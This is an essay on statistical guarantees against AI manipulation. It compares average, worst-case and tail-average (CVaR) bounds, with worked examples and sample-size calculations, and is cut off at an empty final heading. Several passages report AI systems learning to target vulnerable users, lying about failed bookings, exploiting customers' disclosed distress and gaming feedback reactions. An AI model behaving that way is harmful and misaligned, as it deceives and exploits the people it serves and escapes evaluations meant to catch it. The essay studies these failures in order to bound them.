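# Guarantees against AI manipulation between the average user and the worst case: tail averages, worst-group bounds and limits on relative influence

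## What a manipulation guarantee promises, and to how many users

A guarantee against AI manipulation is a claim, backed by data or proof, that an AI system's influence on its users stays under a stated limit. A developer might offer one before releasing a chatbot, and a regulator might demand one. A conversation that barely influences most users can strongly influence a few, so the value of a guarantee depends heavily on which users it covers. The two obvious choices, covering the average user and covering every user, both work poorly.

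### The parts of a guarantee

A developer might promise that after talking to the assistant about vaccines, the average user's belief will be no more than 2 points further in the harmful direction, on a 100-point scale, than it would have been without the assistant. This promise has four parts. The *effect* is the shift in belief, the *baseline* is no assistant, the *threshold* is 2 points, and the *quantifier*, which specifies the users for whom the threshold holds, is "the average user". Changing only the quantifier, to "every user", makes the promise much stronger.

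More exactly, the effect is how much a user's belief or behaviour differs from what it would have been under the baseline, with movement in the harmful direction counting as positive. Somebody has to decide which direction is harmful, which is fairly easy for vaccines but harder for tax policy.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies that measured effects of this kind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges, while a control group flipped through static information cards. Everyone marked their belief again and then received two requests to act on it, one of which involved money. Both the cards and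 the model leaned to one side, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided information. The measured effect would probably have been different if the cards had been balanced.

Choosing a baseline is hard, and the choice matters because almost any system looks harmless compared with a bad enough one. The user's own starting point is a flawed baseline because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, people change without anyone manipulating them, often for the better. For example, a news recommender that keeps its readers informed constantly changes their beliefs. They describe attempts to estimate a person's "natural shifts" instead, meaning how the person would have changed without a recommender. Other candidates are an older model that the developer considers safe, or a feed that no algorithm has filtered.

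### Influence is broader than manipulation

A shift of 30 points could come from good evidence or from a lie. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can weigh and reject, while manipulation gets around the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: whether training rewards the system for changing people, whether the system acts as if planning to do so, whether the person is unaware of the attempt, and whether harm follows. Unawareness is the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people cannot consent to or resist an influence they don't notice.

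A belief score combines honest and manipulative influence, which is why the DeepMind team calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". Counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies is not a reliable substitute, because the team found that the frequency of such tactics did not consistently predict how much the model influenced people.

The numbers in a guarantee therefore measure influence, only part of which is manipulation. A large effect may involve no manipulation. Manipulation may also be present when the effect is small, because sound evidence can pull a user one way while a manipulative appeal pulls the other, and the two cancel out. On the DeepMind account, an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong even if it fails, and no bound on effects can account for failed attempts.

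### A population in which the average looks fine

To illustrate the problem with averages, suppose a million people use an assistant and we know its effect on each of them, which we never do in practice.

| Share of users | People in a million | Effect (points) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 980,000 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 1.99% | 19,900 | 40 | 0.796 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 0.009 |

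The mean effect is 0.98 × 1 + 0.0199 × 40 + 0.0001 × 90 = 1.785 points. The maximum is 90.

An *average-case guarantee* bounds the mean effect over all users. The mean here is 1.785 points, so a developer who promised a mean below 2 would be keeping that promise. A hundred of the million users have had their beliefs swing almost from one end of the scale to the other, but someone who heard only the mean would think everyone had been nudged very slightly. If the assistant had not affected those hundred at all, the mean would have been 1.776, which is only 0.009 points lower, and no realistic experiment could detect the difference.

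The mean also gives the developer odd incentives. Reducing the effect on all 19,900 people in the middle group from 40 points to 1 would lower the mean by 0.776 points. Reducing the already trivial effect on the other 980,000 people by 0.8 points would lower it slightly more, by 0.784 points.

An average is even less informative when effects run in opposite directions, because they cancel. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws on research in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. An average over such a group would describe hardly anyone in it, though the research doesn't establish that social media caused the differences.

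The mean is useful because it tracks total influence, which may be what matters for an election, and because an ordinary randomized experiment can estimate it. If effects were spread evenly across users, the mean would be enough.

There is some reason to think they are not. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for "reality distortion", which covers replies that confirm delusions or supply fabricated information, in 0.076% of the conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a user in severe distress or crisis, and troubling patterns became more common as users' vulnerability rose. They were also more common in conversations about relationships (around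 8%, counting moderate cases) than in those about software development (under 1%). The figures are shares of conversations, not of people, and mostly record potential for harm, so they can't be read as effects on a belief scale.

### How training can create the tail

Training can produce a badly affected minority, which need not be an accident of differences between people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an experiment. The concern was that companies would train chatbots directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. A model that learns to maximize approval may learn to get it by harmful means.

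The researchers used a language model to simulate users, because real users would have been expensive and raised ethical concerns. The chatbot they trained started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples without needing matched pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

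They built four environments, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all:

- In *therapy-talk*, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent urges, and rewarded the chatbot for endorsing what they wanted to do.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a table with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.
- In *action-advice*, users asked whether to try something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher.
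- In *political-questions*, users revealed their own opinion while asking for the chatbot's.

When every user could be exploited in this way, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan. The booking chatbot falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, also became much more harmful after the same training.

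Because most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, the researchers divided the users in *therapy-talk* into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rated sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their worst impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

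A chatbot gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2%. If it encouraged everybody, it would lose the approval of the 98%, and if it encouraged nobody, it would miss the extra approval available from the 2%. The training target was itself an average, and concentrating the harm on a few users maximized it.

Williams and colleagues found that the model could learn to target gameable users without notes about their gullibility. They tested it on an even mix of gameable and other users. When the only difference was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target the red ones, and did so faster than before. When the opening messages were identical, so that the model could tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation, it still learned but made many mistakes. In that test, 75% of conversations with gameable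 users turned harmful, as did 20% of those with the others.

Two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language missed nearly all of this behavior. Scores often barely moved even for models trained wholly on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. These tests average over general-purpose prompts, few of which resemble a message from the vulnerable minority.

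The remedies did little better. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, barely reduced the harm in *therapy-talk* but improved the benchmark scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Having another model screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some environments. In *booking-assistance*, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. A model acting as judge could recognize blatant cases only when shown conversations like those in training, which outsiders usually don't have.

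These results show only that targeting can emerge, which is all the researchers claimed. The users were simulated, and real booking tools do not fail every time. Because there were no human beliefs to measure, the results cover only what the chatbot said.

### What later work confirms

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward probably helped make the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Offline evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the update. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. This is a clear case of aggregate results missing a problem, though there is no evidence that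 the model singled out particular users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case at Meta, which trained a model partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions of real users. The most heavily optimized version drew 28% more of these reactions in a live test but lost some helpfulness and safety. The chatbot visibly gamed the metric by saying goodbye, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one would also expect to find vulnerable users. But the results are broken down only by type of conversation, so they can't show whether the model treated some people differently.

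The evidence from Claude is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, which is the incentive the 2024 experiment assumed. But when they used a standard preference model (the learned scorer that stands in for human ratings during training) to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies changed little. Raw user feedback seems to be a more dangerous training target than the scorers in ordinary use. The effect of safety training is also unsettled. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which adapts three of the 2024 environments, reports that safety training can increase or reduce harm, depending on how the environment is designed.

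Targeting can also arise without feedback training, because a business asks the model to make a sale. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" against "Money is not an issue for me right now." Twelve of the 15 models used disclosed distress or money trouble to steer customers. Across the nine open-source models, after allowing for the matched messages, money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points and distress by 6.7.

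The pattern did not always hold. The same models exploited customers slightly less when they admitted knowing little than when they claimed some knowledge, and two recent GPT models showed no significant targeting of the vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues measured the models' replies, not how those replies affected customers. Nobody has yet shown that training on real users' feedback produces a chatbot that seeks out a small, exploitable minority. The later work does establish that the incentive exists and that many current models will use a disclosed weakness when given a reason to.

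### Why not simply protect everyone?

Averages can hide the people who most need protection. A *worst-case guarantee* addresses this by bounding the effect on every user, including the most susceptible. It has moral appeal, and it is the only kind of guarantee that explicitly covers each of the hundred people in the example.

It also forbids useful speech. An accurate list of a common blood-pressure drug's side effects informs most readers, but it may lead one reader with severe health anxiety to stop taking the drug that evening. A cap of 5 points on every user rules out that reply. Omitting the list doesn't help, because some other reader will take the omission as proof of a cover-up. With enough users, almost any sentence will influence someone strongly, so only a system that behaves exactly like the baseline is certain to keep a tight cap for all of them.

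Raising the threshold enough for the system to pass would make the guarantee almost useless. In the example population, the cap would have to be 90 points on a 100-point scale. A bound is *vacuous* when it is so loose that it rules out no possible outcome. A cap of 100 is vacuous, and a cap of 90 is nearly so.

A guarantee is *checkable* if feasible data, or a proof from accepted assumptions, can establish it. A promise about the mean is checkable, but no sample can establish a promise about the maximum. In the example, a random sample of a thousand users would miss all of the hundred susceptible users about nine times in ten, and a sample that did include one could not rule out someone even more susceptible. A proof would need a theory of how every person reacts to every sentence, and no such theory exists.

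A guarantee could instead regulate the system's conduct rather than its effects, with a rule such as "never encourage self-harm" that holds for every user. Such rules are worth having, and an auditor can check for breaches. But they limit what the system says, and harm can shift to behavior the rule doesn't cover, as it did when the booking chatbot switched from lying to dissuasion.

Three forms of guarantee lie between the average and the worst case. A bound on the *tail average*, also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), limits the mean effect among the most affected fraction of users, say the top 2%. A *worst-group bound*, which comes from distributionally robust optimization, limits the mean effect in every group on a list, or in every group above a given size. A *relative limit*, modelled on the privacy standard differential privacy, caps how many times as likely any output, or any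 user response, can be under the AI system as under the baseline.

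## Bounding the average effect on the most affected users

The *tail average* is the mean effect among the fraction α of users whom an assistant has moved furthest in the harmful direction. For a million users and a tail level α of 2%, it is the average effect on the 20,000 most affected. A tail bound is a promise that this average stays below a threshold c, so a developer who offers one has to commit to both α and c.

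In the example population, the 20,000 most affected users are the 19,900 who shift by 40 points and the 100 who shift by 90. Their average shift is 40.25 points, compared with 1.785 points for the whole population.

The idea comes from finance, where people call it conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Much of that literature instead labels the average by the share of outcomes it leaves out, so its "95% level" usually refers to the worst 5% of outcomes.

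### Why a quantile is not enough

A simpler promise would be that no more than 5% of users shift by more than 1 point. This is a bound on a quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk, and it holds for the example population. It would still hold if the 19,900 people in the middle group shifted by 100 points instead of 40, although the tail average at 5% would rise from 16.7 points to 40.6. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) criticizes safety limits in general for not showing whether an outcome beyond the limit is "merely inconvenience or a disaster".

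| Tail level α | People in a million | Lowest effect that no more than α of users exceed | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 | 16.7 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 1 | 40.25 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 40 | 40.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 40 | 90 |

The tail average is fairly low at 5% because 30,000 of the 50,000 people in the tail have hardly moved. It never falls as α shrinks, and it is never below the quantile at the same level, so a bound of c on the tail average also bounds the quantile by c.

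A tail bound also gives developers better incentives than a bound on the mean. Cutting the middle group's effect from 40 points to 1 would lower the 2% tail average from 40.25 to about 1.4, while cutting the effect on each of the other 980,000 people by 0.8 points would not change it. But the tail average doesn't include harm to people outside the tail. If the assistant began to shift those 980,000 people by 40 points each, the 2% tail average would still be 40.25.

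One remedy is to combine the two measures. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives a weighted mix of the mean and the tail average as one example. With equal weights, the mix is 21 points for the example population, and it would rise to 40 if the other 980,000 people also moved by 40 points. But a low mean can offset a high tail average in the mix, so two separate bounds are safer.

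### Computing the tail average

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that finds the tail average without ranking anyone first. They wanted to choose investments that don't lose too much in bad times, but the formula works equally well for effects on users:

tail average = the minimum, over all thresholds t, of t + (1/α) × mean of max(0, effect − t)

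The last term counts each user by how far their effect exceeds t, and users below t count as zero. At α = 5%, 1/α is 20. With t = 1, the middle group exceeds t by 39 points and the hundred by 89, which gives

1 + 20 × (0.0199 × 39 + 0.0001 × 89) = 1 + 15.7 = 16.7

Other thresholds give larger numbers: 22.1 for t = 10, and 35.7 for t = 0.

Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of users above t, divided by α. The total therefore falls if more than α of users are above t and rises if fewer are. So the minimum is at the quantile, where the formula adds the tail's average excess over the quantile to the quantile itself, which gives the tail average. At α = 0.1%, the best t is 40, and the formula gives 40 + 1,000 × 0.0001 × 50 = 45. At α = 2%, every t from 1 to 40 gives 40.25, because exactly 2% of users are above t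 until t reaches 40.

Since the tail average is the minimum of this expression over t, any choice of t gives a valid upper bound, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. The expression is also convex in t, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and a computer can find it easily. For portfolios, the problem stays easy when the investments are chosen as well, but this does not carry over to training a neural network, because the network's effect on users is not a convex function of its weights.

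The 1999 paper assumes that no outcomes are tied, but 98% of the example population has the same value. A sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, removed that assumption. At α = 5%, averaging only the users above the quantile of 1 point would give 40.25, because they are just 2% of the population. Averaging everyone at or above it would give the overall mean, 1.785. The correct calculation averages the users above 1 point with just the 30,000 tied users needed to fill the 5% tail.

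### The same number as a worst reweighting

*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) also gives a second formula for the tail average, based on reweighting people. Suppose an auditor suspects that the people in a developer's trial differ from those who will use the product. She gives each person in the trial a weight, which makes some kinds of people more common and others rarer, and recomputes the mean effect. Each weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability of meeting that person in the reweighted population divided by the probability in the trial. If the weights average 1 and none may exceed 1/α, the highest mean she can get is the tail average at α.

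Her best strategy is to give the full weight of 1/α to the most affected person, then to the next, and so on down. At that rate the weight runs out after exactly a fraction α of users, and everyone else gets zero, so the new mean is just the mean of the top α. At α = 5% the weight is 20. The hundred grow from 0.01% of the population to 0.2%, the middle group grows from 1.99% to 39.8%, and people who shift by 1 point fill the remaining 60%:

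0.002 × 90 + 0.398 × 40 + 0.6 × 1 = 16.7

The algebra connecting the two formulas is short. For any permitted weights w and any threshold t,

mean of (w × effect) = t + mean of (w × (effect − t)) ≤ t + (1/α) × mean of max(0, effect − t)

The equality holds because the weights average 1, and the inequality holds because every weight is between 0 and 1/α. So for every t, any reweighted average is at most the value of the first formula, and the auditor's strategy reaches that value when t is the quantile.

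Royset describes two imaginary decision makers who arrive at the same number. One trusts the probabilities but fears bad outcomes, and the other cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities. A tail bound on manipulation at 5% therefore also bounds the mean effect in any later user base where no sort of person is more than 20 times as common as in the original one. The bound would still hold if the assistant attracted five times as many lonely people as expected. It would not cover a sort of person who was missing from the original population, because 20 times zero is still zero. The argument also assumes that the assistant affects each person as it did before, so it fails if the developer changes the model.

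Some newer measures restrict the weights further. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cap of 1/α and adds a limit on how far the weights as a whole may depart from the original population. This allows fewer reweightings, so the result cannot exceed the tail average at the same α. Keeping this measure below a given limit is therefore a weaker guarantee than keeping the tail average below the same limit.

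### Groups of size α or more

A tail bound of c means that the mean effect is at most c in every group that makes up at least a fraction α of users. If a group makes up a fraction p of users, where p is at least α, the auditor can give each member a weight of 1/p and everybody else zero, because 1/p is at most 1/α. The weighted mean is then the group's own mean effect, so it cannot exceed c.

The main advantage of a tail bound over checking a list of named groups is that nobody has to name the groups in advance. If 6% of users are in debt, a tail bound at 5% covers them, and it also covers any 6% who share a trait no researcher has thought of. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes CVaR in these terms, as the worst mean loss for subgroups of a particular size. The disadvantage is that the tail average alone doesn't show who is in the worst group, so a developer who exceeds the bound still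 has to find out whom to help.

The bound applies to each group's mean, so a few people in a group can still shift by much more than the bound, just as they can when it applies to the mean of the whole population. A group of 50,000 people could satisfy a bound of 20 points and still include all of the hundred people who shift by 90.

### Groups smaller than α

For smaller groups, a tail bound gives a weaker promise. Suppose that a group of size p, smaller than α, has mean effect m, and that nobody's effect is negative. Add other users to the group until it reaches size α. The newcomers bring the average down the most if their effects are all zero, in which case the enlarged group has a mean of mp/α. The tail bound applies to the enlarged group, so mp/α is at most c, and therefore

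m ≤ cα/p

A group half the size of the tail can have a mean effect of up to 2c, and a group a tenth the size of the tail can have up to 10c. No tighter limit is possible without further information, because a population in which the rest of the tail has zero effect can reach this one.

For the hundred people in the example, p is 0.01%. A promise of 40.25 points at α = 2% bounds their mean effect at 40.25 × 0.02/0.0001 = 8,050 points, which is vacuous because the scale stops at 100. Even an excellent threshold of 1 point at α = 2% gives a bound of 200 points, and a threshold of 45 points at α = 0.1% gives 450, so both of these bounds are vacuous too.

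The formula assumes that nobody's effect is negative. If the assistant moves some users in the beneficial direction, their negative effects could offset harm to a small group inside the tail, and the formula would understate that harm. The developer can prevent this by counting beneficial effects as zero before averaging.

The same inequality limits how many people can suffer a large effect. If a fraction q of users shift by at least x points, and x is greater than c, then q is at most cα/x. With c = 5 points and α = 1%, at most about 556 people in a million can shift by 90 points or more, though the bound doesn't cap the effect on those people.

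### Coherence

Other measures give extra weight to the worst outcomes too. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and calls measures with all four "coherent". The tail average is coherent, and the properties translate easily to effects on users.

*Monotonicity* means that if no user's effect goes up, the score doesn't go up. The mean plus one standard deviation, a popular safety margin, violates this. Suppose everyone shifts by 10 points, so the score is 10. If we then protect 1% of users completely, the mean falls to 9.9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 1. The score goes up to about 10.9, although nobody is worse off.

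*Scaling* means that doubling every effect doubles the score, so switching from a 10-point to a 100-point scale changes only the units. A related property is that adding one point to every effect adds one point to the score. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing algorithms with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that does not scale in this way. The coefficient could show that harm is unequal, but limiting it would not limit harm, because it is zero whenever the effect on everyone is the same, even if that effect is 90 points.

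A measure is *subadditive* if the score for two effects together is never more than the sum of their separate scores. Quantiles are not subadditive. Suppose an assistant has two features, each of which shifts a different 3% of users by 50 points and has no effect on anyone else. At α = 5%, each feature has a quantile of zero, because it affects fewer than 5% of users. Together they affect 6%, and the quantile rises to 50. Two teams could therefore each certify their feature as harmless and ship a harmful product. The tail average is 30 for each feature and 50 for the two together, so the sum of the separate scores, 60, is an upper bound on the combined effect. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value-at-risk (a quantile) with expected shortfall (a tail average) in its 2016 rules on market risk, partly for this reason.

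The guarantee holds only if the features' effects on each person are additive. If one feature makes users trust the assistant and the other exploits that trust, the combined effect on a person may be larger than the sum of their separate effects, and no property of the tail average can rule that out.

### From finance to fairness

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, brought the tail average into research on algorithmic fairness. A classifier that predicts who will repay a loan, for example, may make more errors for some groups than for others. To address this, they trained the classifier to minimize the tail average of the groups' mean losses. If each person is their own group, this becomes a tail average over individuals, as in a manipulation guarantee.

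They gave new, fairness-based reasons for the properties. Without subadditivity, for example, someone could improve the score by dividing people into finer groups. They also added requirements, including that the score exceed the mean whenever groups fare differently and that it depend only on the distribution of losses, not on who bears them.

That last requirement is debatable for manipulation, since many people would consider a 40-point shift worse in a child than in an adult. A developer who agrees can multiply the effects on children by some factor before ranking users. Williamson and Menon similarly let the designer give some groups more weight than others.

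In their experiments on one synthetic dataset and one set of census records with gender as the sensitive feature, focusing on a smaller tail made the classifiers fairer but less accurate. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) later applied the tail average to the gaps between many groups, as a more lenient substitute for the largest gap. Tail averages are harder to apply to manipulation, because an auditor can look up a classifier's error on a given person but not a chatbot's effect on them.

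### Choosing α

Given the cα/p formula, one can choose α by deciding which small groups the guarantee should protect and finding out how small they are. People in a mental health crisis are an obvious example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI's chief executive had reported that month, to get about 560,000 people.

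With a threshold of c = 5 points, a tail bound would permit the following maximum mean effects in two of these groups.

| Tail level α | Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) | Suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 357 (vacuous) | 167 (vacuous) |
| 1% | 71 | 33 |
| 0.15% | 11 | 5 |
| 0.07% | 5 | 5 |

The levels that Rockafellar and Uryasev list as common in finance correspond to an α of 10%, 5% or 1%. A bound at 10% or 5% would guarantee these groups nothing, and a bound at 1% would guarantee them little. To protect people with signs of psychosis as strongly as everyone else, α has to be 0.07% or less.

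The prevalence figures are rough. OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, and that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms, so the true shares could be smaller. The figures also cover a single week, and more people go through a crisis at some point in a year, so a guarantee about effects over a year could reasonably use a larger α. Because the categories overlap, their sum of 0.37% is only an upper limit on the combined share.

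A bigger uncertainty is whether these are the people a chatbot influences most, since someone may be highly suggestible without ever typing anything alarming. A tail bound helps here because it requires only an estimate of the vulnerable group's size and covers any group of that size, whoever its members are.

A guarantee with a small α is hard to verify because few people are in the tail. Even if all 10,101 participants in the DeepMind studies had talked to a model, a tail of 0.07% would have contained only seven of them. A developer can partly address this by promising several thresholds at once, such as 2 points on average, 5 points at α = 5% and 20 points at α = 0.1%. The last is the hardest to establish, but it is the only one that offers much assurance to someone in crisis.

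The right α also depends on the product. A companionship app probably has more vulnerable users than a coding assistant. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single level suits all applications and users. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, they trained language models whose level can be adjusted at the time of use. But their tail consists of a model's worst possible replies to a given prompt, and the training objective then averages over prompts. If only a vulnerable minority writes a certain kind of prompt, the harm to them can still disappear in that average. A developer who advertises "CVaR training" may therefore not have limited the harm to the most affected users.

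### Does any α above zero abandon someone?

Whatever α a developer chooses, some people belong to groups too small for the bound to protect. In the example, a developer could increase the effect on the hundred people from 90 points to the full 100 and keep the 2% tail average at 40.25 by reducing the middle group's effect from 40 points to 39.95. Under such a guarantee, a tiny benefit to many people can offset severe harm to a few. The same people may lose out each time, if whatever makes them susceptible to one chatbot makes them susceptible to the next.

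Williamson and Menon point out that as α shrinks to zero, the tail average becomes the maximin principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. When the tail includes everyone, it becomes an average of the kind that the economist John Harsanyi defended. The choice of α is therefore partly a moral choice between these positions, and no prevalence estimate can settle it.

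But at α = 0 the tail bound is the worst-case guarantee and has the same problems. Rockafellar gives the example of a building that has to withstand storms, floods and earthquakes. If the engineers must guarantee that it survives anything, there may be no design they are allowed to build. A chatbot's developer would face the same problem, and a guarantee that nobody can meet would not make the hundred people any safer.

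The objection is right that a tail bound does not protect every user, and a developer who implies otherwise is misleading people. It is a weaker argument against having the bound at all, because the bound still limits how many people can be badly affected, and a developer can also add rules of conduct that hold for every user. The developer should tell the public plainly about the gap. For a service with 800 million weekly users, an α of 0.1% limits only the average effect on the 800,000 most affected people, and any one of them may be affected far more than that average.

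## Testing a tail bound on a sample of people

A developer who has chosen a tail level and a threshold still needs evidence that the assistant meets them. Averaging the worst effects in a sample of users would require measuring the effect on each person, which is impossible because nobody can observe what a participant would have believed without the assistant. Even if individual effects could be measured, certifying the assistant would take far more people than most studies recruit, and the sample would leave out many of the people the guarantee is meant to protect.

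### Finding nobody who is badly affected

Suppose the auditor tests n randomly chosen users and none of them shifts by more than 20 points. If a fraction p of all users would shift by more than that, the sample includes none of them with probability (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fraction is at most 3/n, but can't rule out a smaller fraction.

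Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The 3 changes with the confidence level, rising to about 4.6 at 99%, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula.

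For a service with 100 million users, a clean result leaves room for the following numbers of severe cases.

| People tested, none badly affected | Share of users who could still be | Head count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

These figures are correct only if the test detects every severe case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. If the auditor's questionnaire detects only half of the severe cases, every head count in the table doubles.

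The rule also gives a tail bound. Any threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula yields a valid upper bound, so the auditor can set t to 20, provided she chose that number before seeing the data. At most 3/n of users exceed it, by at most 80 points each, which gives

tail average ≤ 20 + (1/α) × (3/n) × 80

With 1,000 people and α = 5%, the bound is 24.8 points, which is respectable. At α = 0.1%, the same clean sample gives a vacuous bound of 260 points, and the auditor would need 30,000 people to bring it down to 28.

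No method can avoid this without assuming something about how effects are distributed. Even if nobody in a sample of n people moves, a fraction 3/n of users might still move by the full 100 points, which would make the tail average 300/(nα). To reduce this uncertainty to 5 points, the auditor needs at least 60/α people.

### A bound for any distribution

About 20 in every 1,000 users in the example population shift by 40 points, so a sample would include some of them. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived a bound that works for such a sample, provided that it is random and the scale has a maximum.

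The bound rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW), which limits how far a sample can stray from its population. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of the sample at or below a given effect exceeds the population's share by no more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

and this holds for every possible effect at once. At 95% confidence, ε is 3.87 percentage points for 1,000 people and 0.387 for 100,000.

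Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, put the consequence for the tail average in a readable form. The worst population that the inequality allows looks like the sample, except that a fraction ε of users has jumped from the bottom of the ranking to the top of the scale. Its tail then consists of a fraction ε of users at 100 points, followed by the most affected people in the sample until the tail is full:

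tail average ≤ (ε/α) × 100 + (1 − ε/α) × (the sample's tail average at level α − ε)

In a sample of 1,000 people from the example population, 980 shift by 1 point and 20 shift by 40. The 5% tail has 50 places. The formula fills 38.7 of them with imaginary people at 100 points, who contribute 77 points to the average, and the other 11.3 with real participants at 40, who contribute 9. The bound is therefore 86 points, although the true tail average is 16.7. With a sample of 100,000, the imaginary people contribute about 8 points and the bound drops to 24.

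If ε is as large as α, imaginary users fill the whole tail and the bound is 100. At α = 0.1%, this happens with any sample of fewer than about 1.5 million people. The next table shows how many people the auditor needs to limit the imaginary users' contribution to 5 points, and the minimum number that any method would need.

| Tail level α | Minimum for any method | Needed with DKW |
|---|---|---|
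| 5% | 1,200 | 240,000 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 6 million |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 600 million |
| 0.07% | 86,000 | 1.2 billion |

A service with 100 million users has too few people for a sample of 600 million. The sample sizes in the DKW column grow so fast because halving α quadruples them, while the minimum only doubles.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* that the inequality's single band around the distribution bounds the mean, the quantiles and the tail averages at once, with no loss of confidence from bounding several quantities. A developer who promises 2 points on average and 5 points at α = 5% can therefore test both promises on the same people.

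Testing on a sample also gives a reason to prefer tail averages to quantiles. In the example population, exactly 2% of users shift by more than 1 point, so the 98% quantile is 1. But any sound upper bound has to allow for the possibility that slightly more than 2% do, so it stays at 40 however many people the auditor tests. Tail averages don't jump like this, and their bounds approach the true value as the sample grows.

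### Sharper bounds

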